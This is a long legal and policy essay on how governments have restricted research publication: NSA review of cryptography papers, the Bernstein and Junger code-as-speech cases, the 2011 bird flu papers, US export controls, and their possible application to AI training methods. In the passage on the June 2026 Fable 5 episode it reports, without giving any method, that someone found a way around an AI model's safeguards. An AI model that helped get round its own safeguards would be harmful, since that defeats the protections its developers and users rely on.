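Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, argued publicly that open research on codes could damage national security. The agency wanted a law requiring authors to submit their papers. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group of academics and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and in February 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and explain why, an advisory committee could consider disputes, and the author would remain free to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that even voluntary review would inhibit research and that the NSA had not shown that open publication did harm.

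Researchers sent in papers for some years, and the NSA asked few of them for changes. This record is hard to interpret. The agency may have found little to object to, researchers with the most sensitive results may not have submitted them, or reviewers may have kept quiet because objecting would have revealed to the author that the result was important. The practice faded as the field grew. Nobody faced a penalty for ignoring it, and it did not bind researchers in Europe, Israel or elsewhere, who published in the same journals and spoke at the same conferences.

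The NSA had more success with a single company. In the mid-1970s, IBM researchers designing the Data Encryption Standard, which became the American government's code for unclassified data, discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the design against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, discovered the attack independently and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known of it. The secret lasted about fifteen years. IBM employed, and could control, the researchers who knew of it, and had its own reasons to cooperate with the government. Gregory Breit's wartime committee had similar advantages, but the 1981 arrangement depended on scattered academics who mostly made their careers by publishing.

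### Bernstein and the encryption licence

The best-known court case began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He had heard that the government restricted exports of encryption but allowed exports of one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output of fixed length from which the input can't in practice be recovered. In a 1996 court declaration, Bernstein recalled thinking it was silly to treat the two differently. He wrote Snuffle, a small program that converts a one-way hash function into an encryption system. Two people who share a secret key can use it to encrypt and decrypt messages one character at a time, without waiting for a complete message.

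Bernstein described Snuffle in a mathematical paper, in source code, and later in plain English instructions that followed the code step by step. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued. In June 1995, according to a footnote in the Ninth Circuit's opinion, the department clarified that its rules restricted the code and the instructions but not the paper.

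In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose new rules treated posting source code on the internet as an export unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners out. A printed book containing the same code needed no licence, though the department reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit appeals court held, by two judges to one, that these rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

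Judge Betty Fletcher first considered whether source code counts as expression. A computer cannot use source code until another program, a compiler, translates it into object code, the ones and zeros it runs. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read. She found that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them, much as mathematicians use equations. She considered it irrelevant that Bernstein could have used ordinary prose, because Adam Smith's success in writing economics without equations would not justify censoring economists who use them.

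The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without anyone understanding it. Fletcher replied that expression keeps its protection even if it has a useful function. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this could not give the government power over speech. People now routinely instruct AI systems in plain English, and a coding system may be able to produce a working program from a clear written description of a training method. If expression lost its protection because a machine could use it, much technical prose would lose protection too.

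The court then looked at the licensing process, in which the only standard was whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". This left officials almost complete discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Rejected applicants could not go to court. Fletcher compared this with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court required a licensing system to limit any restraint to a brief, specified period, provide prompt judicial review, and make the censor go to court and prove the case. She found that the encryption rules did not meet these requirements. She also found evidence that cryptographers were already censoring themselves.

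Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw encryption source code as a tool for building a machine, and thought most people export it to use it, not to discuss it. He thought Bernstein might be able to show that the rules violated his own rights as an academic, but could not have them struck down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher but conceded that Nelson had a point about the code's function, and suggested that the Supreme Court take the case.

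Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she left open what a better-designed licensing system could do. Congress could read this as partial guidance for AI and conclude that a review of research papers would need clear criteria, short deadlines and a duty on the government to go to court. But those features would not be enough on their own, because a rule against publishing AI training methods would be aimed at ideas. Fletcher added that efforts to block scientific ideas, as opposed to encryption products, would appear to "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

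Lawyers cannot rely on the May 1999 opinion as precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999, when it voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules for publicly available source code, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. According to the case summary *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016), the judge ruled against him in July 2003 because he lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of injury that allows a person to sue.

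Accounts of *Bernstein* often contain errors. Snuffle encrypted messages, but Mark and Scher describe it as a tool for finding security flaws. The court withdrew its own opinion after the government asked for a rehearing, but they say the government withdrew the case before it could reach the Supreme Court. The panel expressed no view on object code, because Bernstein wanted to publish only source code. Mark and Scher say the panel disclaimed the idea that object code is speech, and they argue from this that courts would not protect model weights. Their conclusion about weights may still be right, but *Bernstein* gives it little support.

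### Junger and Corley

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption source code on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department allowed him to export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained code, but required a licence for an electronic version containing controlled software. He sued and lost in the trial court, which held that encryption source code was not expressive enough for the First Amendment to protect.

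In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. They held that the First Amendment protects source code as a means of exchanging ideas about programming, but that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. They did not decide whether national security justified the encryption rules. Because the government had amended those rules, they told the trial court to consider whether Junger could still challenge them. In *The Bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*, Junger remarked on the odd result that his case, which he had lost at first, became the leading authority that programs are speech. Bernstein had won twice, but the opinion in his favour no longer stood.

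*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how limited that protection may be. Eric Corley published *2600*, a magazine for hackers, and its website carried DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. Film studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that bans the distribution of such tools. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed that computer code can be speech and did not limit this to source code. It observed that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. But it still upheld an order forbidding Corley to post the program or knowingly link to it.

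The judges reasoned that the law targeted what DeCSS did, not what it expressed. Such a restriction does not have to meet Stewart's test of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction must not burden much more speech than necessary. The judges accepted preventing the unauthorised copying of films as such an interest. If a court treated a program for training AI models in the same way, the government would have a much easier case than it had against publication of the Pentagon Papers.

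A research paper is harder to treat this way. DeCSS was a finished tool that a person with no technical knowledge could download and run, whereas a paper on a new training method is mostly explanation, and the reader has to implement the method. Together, the decisions suggest that courts would protect a paper more than runnable training code. Source code published to explain a method falls somewhere between the two, and the Supreme Court has not settled how to treat it.

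### How AI research compares

Like Snuffle, an AI training method is mathematics that also works as a tool. Researchers usually explain it in equations and often publish a program alongside. Because the courts distinguish explanation from function, officials could defend a ban on code most easily, but a competent engineer can often rebuild the code from the paper. A ban on the paper would do more to stop the method spreading, but it would face the strongest constitutional objection. The State Department ended up in much the same position when it cleared Bernstein's equations while still restricting his program. Today's export rules are more permissive and largely exempt published research.

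Cryptography also shows how difficult it is to restrict a field once private researchers have become good at it. In 1977 the NSA faced only a small group of academics and still could not control what they published. In AI the strongest research has been private from the start, and it involves many more people in many more countries. Secrecy would probably last longest inside a company whose interests match the government's, as IBM's did. Even then, others may discover the same thing, as Biham and Shamir did.

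The largest difference from cryptography is that no agency has a lead in AI comparable to the NSA's in codes. After decades of secret work, the NSA could often tell whether a result was new or dangerous, although it might have had to reveal what it knew to explain an objection fully. It could assess the codebreaking results that AI companies withheld in 2026, but not necessarily a new way of training language models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, examines finished systems, which takes different skills from predicting what a method will make possible. A government reviewer of training methods would probably need help from engineers at the leading companies, who compete with many of the authors and would gain an early look at their work.

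## The bird flu papers of 2011 and the rules that followed

In 2011, biologists disputed whether to publish the work of two research groups that had altered a deadly bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between mammals. A United States advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind about three months later. The Dutch government made one of the groups apply for an export licence before publishing. Since then, the United States has mostly not restricted finished papers and has focused on which experiments can receive federal money.

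### The two experiments

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that was devastating bird populations. It rarely infected people and did not pass easily between them. But *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that it killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. Health officials feared that it would mutate into a form that spreads from person to person.

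Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could travel through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers commonly use as a model for humans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, helped pay for both studies. The studies showed that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which scientists had not known. They also identified some of the genetic changes responsible, so a reader with the right skills might be able to make such a virus.

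Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

### The request to leave out details

American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board could not block or change them. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions but not the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the health department agreed and passed this on to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation.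 The government also promised to find a secure way to give the details to people who legitimately needed them.

The board was worried about accidents as well as terrorism. *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that the board feared publication would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

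The plan to give the details to approved readers was never carried out. Many of the people with the best claim to see them were health officials and influenza researchers in other countries, including those where the virus was circulating. Someone had to decide who qualified, send them the details and stop them from sharing the details further. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

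The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) mentions complex questions about controlled access, "many of them legal issues", but does not list them. The rules of the time make some easy to identify. Classification, the only control that President Reagan's directive allowed on fundamental research, would have shut out most foreign health officials. Export law exempts published research, but the exemption might not have covered details the journals left out, so sending those details abroad might have required licences. Members of the public might also have been able to use freedom of information law to request any copy an agency held.

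In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought experts together in Geneva, where Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Afterwards, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication, and Fouchier and Kawaoka revised both papers.

### The reversal

The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. It read the new versions, questioned the authors and heard a classified security briefing. All 18 voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. Twelve voted to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications, and six voted against.

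The majority thought the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that other countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be withholding useful health information. The minority believed that Fouchier's virus was as dangerous as the natural strain and that his paper would directly help someone misuse it. They also doubted the promised benefits, because they thought natural viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was too poor to catch a transmissible strain before it spread.

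The written findings therefore attribute the reversal mainly to new scientific information. Berns said that the failure of the plan for approved readers also contributed. This is one member's account, but it is plausible, because without a secure channel the board could only publish the details for everyone or withhold them from everyone. The vote does not show how many members would have preferred to restrict the details if a channel had existed. Both sides agreed that the government badly needed a secure channel.

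The board's standard favoured open communication unless others could directly misuse the information to create a significant, near-term risk, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. The board only gave advice, so the First Amendment did not require it to use any particular test. Yet the first part of its standard resembles Justice Stewart's requirement of direct and immediate damage, so it too would allow the publication of most AI training methods. The second part could cover a method whose dangers emerge slowly, but reviewers would have to be confident about consequences years ahead.

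In April the NIH director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, the American debate had taken Dutch officials by surprise, and they saw an export licence as their only available instrument. European Union law controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript to an American journal as such an export, apparently the first time a European government had done so.

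Dutch scientists called the licence requirement censorship. Fouchier resisted at first, then applied under protest. If he had published without a licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to The Trench, a website on biological and chemical disarmament. The government granted the licence in April 2012.

Erasmus Medical Center then sued to overturn the principle that scientists need export licences for their papers. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The court reasoned that publishing without a permit would have breached European legislation against the spread of biological weapons, according to DutchNews.nl's *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013). Under the ruling, similar Dutch studies would need permits too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on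 publishing H5N1 findings*.

An appeal court in Amsterdam set this ruling aside in the summer of 2015 on procedural grounds. Fouchier had applied for a licence and the government had granted it, so the appeal judges held that the lower court should not have decided the case. They did not rule on whether a manuscript can count as an export or whether the government may demand a licence for one.

This reasoning makes the requirement hard to challenge. A scientist who gets a licence has nothing left to sue about, while one who publishes without a licence risks prison. Only someone whose application the government refused would have a clear case, and a government that wanted to avoid a ruling could grant the licence, as the Dutch government did. The American government also avoided a final decision in *Bernstein* by loosening its encryption rules.

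### Control through research funding

In March 2012 the board said officials should identify dangerous research early, rather than when a manuscript was ready for publication. The day before the board announced its reversal, the government had issued the first of a series of policies for doing this. Each applies when scientists ask for federal money.

| Date | Policy | Research it covers | What follows |
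|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Oversight of dual-use research | Work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins that could have any of seven effects, such as easier spread | The funding agency weighs the risks and can require safeguards or refuse the money |
| February 2013 | Health department framework for H5N1 | Work likely to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | The department must approve the project before an agency can fund it |
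| October 2014 | Funding pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No federal funding except in urgent cases |
| January and December 2017 | White House guidance, then a health department framework | Work likely to create a pathogen that is highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans | The department reviews each project against eight criteria |
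| May 2024 | Combined policy | Similar, but also pathogens that cause only moderate disease | Department-level review |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Work with any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes and serious harm to society | No federal funding, and outside review of borderline projects |

The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, including shipments of live anthrax. The two research groups finished their H5N1 experiments before any of these policies existed. If the 2012 policy had been in force when they first applied for funding, their proposals would have triggered a review.

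Officials also began to consider publication before funding an experiment. The 2013 framework required that scientists expect to share their results broadly. The 2017 guidance asked only that they communicate results "responsibly", because broad sharing could sometimes increase the risk of misuse. An official can therefore refuse to fund an experiment whose results would be too dangerous to publish, so that nobody has to decide later what to remove from the paper.

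This approach depends on scientists and officials recognising a dangerous project before it starts. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties in advance, since otherwise the experiment would be unnecessary. Epstein replies that a policy meant to prevent harm has to rely on predictions. The 2024 policy was meant to address the objection by covering outcomes that relevant experts would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood".

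In practice, the health department reviewed only four projects under the 2017 framework in about seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. In a survey of biosafety professionals, however, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the system missed most of the research it was meant to cover.

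The definitions also caused political trouble. "Gain-of-function" can mean any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, or only the dangerous changes that require special review. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had paid for gain-of-function research at a laboratory in Wuhan, China, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, insisted it had not, but they were using different meanings of the term. A rule against funding "dangerous capabilities research" in AI would risk the same confusion.

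### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

In May 2025, a day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It suspended federal funding for research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work and ordered a replacement for the policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026.

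The new policy bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of producing outcomes such as a more harmful or more transmissible pathogen, if the consequences for society could be serious. Borderline projects can receive funding only after an independent body confirms that the ban does not cover them. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) concludes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

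Even this policy only suggests that editors consider reviewing risky manuscripts more strictly than usual, and does not order journals to withhold anything. A funded researcher's safety plan may include warning a journal before submitting a paper. Institutions that take federal money must avoid releasing information that compromises national security.

By mid-November 2026 the new system was still incomplete. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance in one passage and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued the guidance and set up the new reviews. The law firm Jones Day (2026) noted on 17 November that a working group would explore further rules, including for privately funded research.

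### Why funding conditions raise fewer free speech problems

When the government declines to pay for an experiment, it does not forbid anyone to speak, because the scientist can look for money elsewhere, do the work and publish it. Agencies reject most research proposals, and the First Amendment does not entitle anyone to a grant. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), when it let the government bar family-planning clinics from using federal grants for abortion counselling. The government could choose which activities to support, and the clinics could still offer that counselling through separate programmes with other money.

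Grant conditions that control what recipients say are more vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving money to fight HIV to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its own programme pays for, but it cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. In a case closer to scientific publishing, *Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal trial judge rejected a contract clause that required researchers working on an artificial heart to get official approval before publishing preliminary results.

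The biological policies mostly avoid this problem because they restrict experiments, not papers. Their penalties apply to broken agreements and false statements, not directly to publication. An institution that breaks the 2026 rules can lose its grants and its eligibility for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that an institution that falsely certifies its compliance may face a fraud claim under the False Claims Act.

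An agency that funds university research on AI could use the same approach and decline to support work likely to produce a large compute multiplier, so it would not need to censor the paper. But it would have to predict which projects would do that, and it would have nothing like the virologists' list of properties that make a pathogen more dangerous.

### Privately funded research

A president can set conditions on federal money but cannot regulate what private organisations do with their own money unless Congress has passed a law allowing it. The U.S. government acknowledges in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping all such research would need further legislation. Congress could have covered privately funded work in December 2022, when it passed the first statute on enhanced pandemic pathogens, but it limited the law to federally funded projects.

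Under the 2026 policy, an institution that receives any federal life sciences money must check all of its life sciences research, including work that others pay for, and report the risky projects each year. The policy only encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent procedures, though it warns that failing to do so could affect their chances of future funding. It does not cover purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern takes part.

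Private companies do most frontier AI research and fund it with money from investors and customers. Conditions on government grants would therefore fall mainly on university researchers, who have fewer chips and are less likely to make the most valuable discoveries. This gap in coverage matters most for companies that publish their methods openly, such as DeepSeek, which has no American grant that could be withdrawn.

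The government buys AI services, so it could make research review a condition of its contracts. But a company that earns most of its money elsewhere could give up the contracts, and a condition restricting what the company published about its own research would raise the issue the Court decided in 2013.

The select agent law may offer a way to cover private pathogen research without a new statute, because it lets the government regulate dangerous pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds the research. Epstein suggests adding enhanced pandemic pathogens to the law's list, defined by how easily they spread and how severe a disease they cause. He warns that courts might find such a definition too vague for researchers to know what the law forbids. A law against dangerous AI methods would be at least as open to this objection, and it could not rely on controlling a physical organism.

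## Export controls and their exemption for published research

The Dutch government required a licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper because it regarded sending the manuscript abroad as an export of technology. The United States also controls technology exports, but it exempts almost everything that authors publish or submit for publication. The Commerce Department can therefore forbid a company to explain a controlled method to a foreign employee, but it usually cannot stop the company from posting the same method online. Officials have narrowed this exemption for encryption software and for files used to make guns, and they could do the same for AI methods.

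### What counts as an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to goods, software and "technology", meaning information required to develop, produce or use an item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that may need a licence, depending on the destination. Unlisted items need one only in special cases, such as a shipment to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company. The list covers the weights of some AI models but not training methods in general, so an American company can usually explain an unpublished training method to a foreign partner without a licence.

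Sharing listed information can also count as an export even if the information never crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A conversation, an email or a look at a screen can be a release if it reveals the technology. American citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

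Suppose BIS required a licence to export a certain AI training method to China. An engineer in San Francisco who explained the method to a Chinese colleague on a work visa would count as exporting it to China, so their company would need a licence first. The company would not need a licence to post a full description on its public website, even though people in China could download it. Its engineers could then discuss the published description with the Chinese colleague without a licence.

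### Published information and fundamental research

Two provisions produce this result. The first is in the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule. It treats information as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The rule also covers manuscripts that authors send to co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organisers, at home or abroad, in the hope of publishing them, and it explicitly includes algorithms. An American scientist in Fouchier's position would need no Commerce licence to submit the paper.

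Section 734.8 exempts the results of fundamental research even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish and have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university group can therefore discuss unfinished results with its foreign students. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exemption applies even if no journal ever accepts the work. The section defines fundamental research much as President Reagan's 1985 directive did.

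A company can also use this exemption, but only while it intends to publish. Once it decides to keep a result secret, the result falls under the regulations. As AI companies publish less, the regulations cover more of their methods, although most sharing would need a licence only if BIS listed the method or sent the company a special notice.

Prepublication review can also end the exemption. Researchers who let someone else veto publication generally lose the exemption until the veto lapses, with narrow exceptions such as a short delay to protect a patent. Researchers who voluntarily submit their work to government review keep the exemption if they release the work in line with the result. Cryptographers who sent their papers to the NSA in the 1980s would have qualified. A compulsory review of AI papers would probably not qualify. While an official considered a paper on a listed method, its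 authors might therefore need a licence to discuss it with their foreign students.

### Files that produce guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times within days. The State Department, which then controlled exports of most firearms, told the group to take the files down while it decided whether they needed a licence. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the order was a prior restraint. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit appeals court voted two to one not to suspend the rules while the case continued. It reasoned, much as Judge Warren had about the hydrogen bomb article, that nobody could recall the files once they were online, whereas the group's loss would be temporary. It did not decide whether the rules violated the First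 Amendment.

The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish. Washington and other states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan. In January 2020 the government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department's. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stressed in the rule that it was not deregulating the firearms and would still require authorisation to export them to any country. But Commerce, unlike State, exempts published information from its controls, so BIS added an exception, section 734.7(c), to keep the gun files controlled.

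Washington and other states sued again, and on 6 March 2020 a judge ordered the government to leave the files under State Department control. The Ninth Circuit vacated that order in 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) then announced that control of the files had passed to Commerce. The states wanted stricter rules, so the case did not test whether a publisher could defeat the exception under the First Amendment.

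The exception covers only software or technology that someone posts on the internet in an electronic format and that is ready to go into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a gun or its frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism. A gunsmith can still post an essay on how pistols work or publish the same design in a printed book. The limit BIS chose is close to the line the Second Circuit drew in *Corley*, where the judges restricted a program because of what it did.

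An AI equivalent of the rule on gun files might cover training code that is ready to run on a cluster of AI chips. Officials could tell fairly easily whether a file met that description, but engineers could still rebuild the program from the paper. The training script would save a capable laboratory perhaps a few weeks of work, whereas a gun file replaces most of a machinist's skill. If AI coding systems can work directly from the paper, a court might have to decide whether plain English is "ready for insertion" into a machine, as the gun rule puts it.

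The encryption rules are a broader model. BIS excludes much encryption software from the publication exemption, and section 734.17 still generally treats posting it online as an export. The judges in *Bernstein* found this approach unconstitutional, but their opinion was withdrawn. BIS has since released publicly available source code from control if it meets certain conditions. An author whose code uses standard methods has to do almost nothing to meet them.

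### From model weights to model access

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first controls on AI models themselves. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that companies would need authorisation to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to a broad set of countries. The controls applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations.

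The rule did not cover any model whose weights were widely available. It also did not cover closed models weaker than the best open one, even if they exceeded the threshold. A developer could therefore need a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them worldwide. A strong open model from China would also free weaker closed American models from control, presumably because there was little point restricting what foreigners could already match.

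The threshold would also have become less effective as methods improved. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about sixfold each year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated in 2025, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with a thirty-sixth of the compute, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule did not restrict the publication of those methods.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. In August 2026, Part 734 still contained the rule's provision on weights produced abroad, so the government had stopped applying the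 rule without removing all of its text.

The administration then went further than the rule it had abandoned. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5, a public version of a more restricted model with strong hacking abilities. According to a source close to the company quoted in the Miami Herald, the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or the related model Mythos 5.

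Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, traces the finding to Amazon researchers and says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, it turned both models off for everyone.

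Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the 2018 Act, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
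- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The letter does not fit comfortably under either the military intelligence regulation or the 2018 Act. The regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person in the world. The Act calls for a public notice process before the government identifies an emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later testified that such letters did not need the interagency review that licence applications get.

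A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. A customer types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the code or the training method. As Mayer Brown points out, BIS had said in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS the power over remote access that the letter assumed it had. Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies can use a model's answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export, even though skilled people can work backwards from it to the source code.

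Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have invoked the publication exemption because the software was so widely available. That argument seems doubtful, since section 734.7 requires that the public receive a copy it can pass on, and Anthropic sold access to the models without providing one.

On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases and report malicious activity. CAISI had tested Anthropic's improved safeguards and judged them extremely strong. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Mondaq,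 Mythos 5 remained available only for selected or approved cybersecurity work.

A similar letter about a training method would avoid one of these objections, because explaining a method to a foreign colleague plainly reveals information, while answering a customer's question may not. BIS could send such a letter without publicly naming the method. The letter would disrupt any AI company that employs many foreign researchers. But BIS can only require licences for items that fall under the regulations, and published information does not. A company could therefore end the restriction by publishing the method, defeating the letter's purpose. Few companies would want to, since they would lose the method's commercial value and anger the government. Kessler told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

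The administration has so far not restricted the open release of model weights. In August 2026 it finished a voluntary system for reviewing new models, which reportedly does not cover models with published weights (Tech Brew, *The White House sets open weights free*).

### Why security researchers objected in 2015

Export controls treat private sharing differently from publication, which became a problem for computer security researchers more than a decade ago. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries, including the United States and most of the European Union, that agree on lists of military and dual-use exports for their governments to control. In December 2013 the group added tools for "intrusion software", programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs, because companies had been selling spying tools to repressive governments. The new entries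 covered systems for building, operating or delivering such programs, and technology for developing them.

BIS proposed matching American rules in May 2015. Researchers responded that the technology entry would cover much of their ordinary work. Someone who finds a software flaw often writes a program that exploits it and sends the program privately to the software's maker, who may be abroad. Companies also discuss flaws within multinational teams, and each discussion could be a deemed export. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

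As with AI methods, the rules did not cover published information. A researcher could legally have published an exploit where anyone, including criminals, could read it, but might have needed a licence to warn a foreign company privately so that it could fix the flaw. Similarly, if an AI training technique were listed, a scientist who discovered that it produced dangerous behaviour might need a licence to warn a laboratory in London but not to publish the details online.

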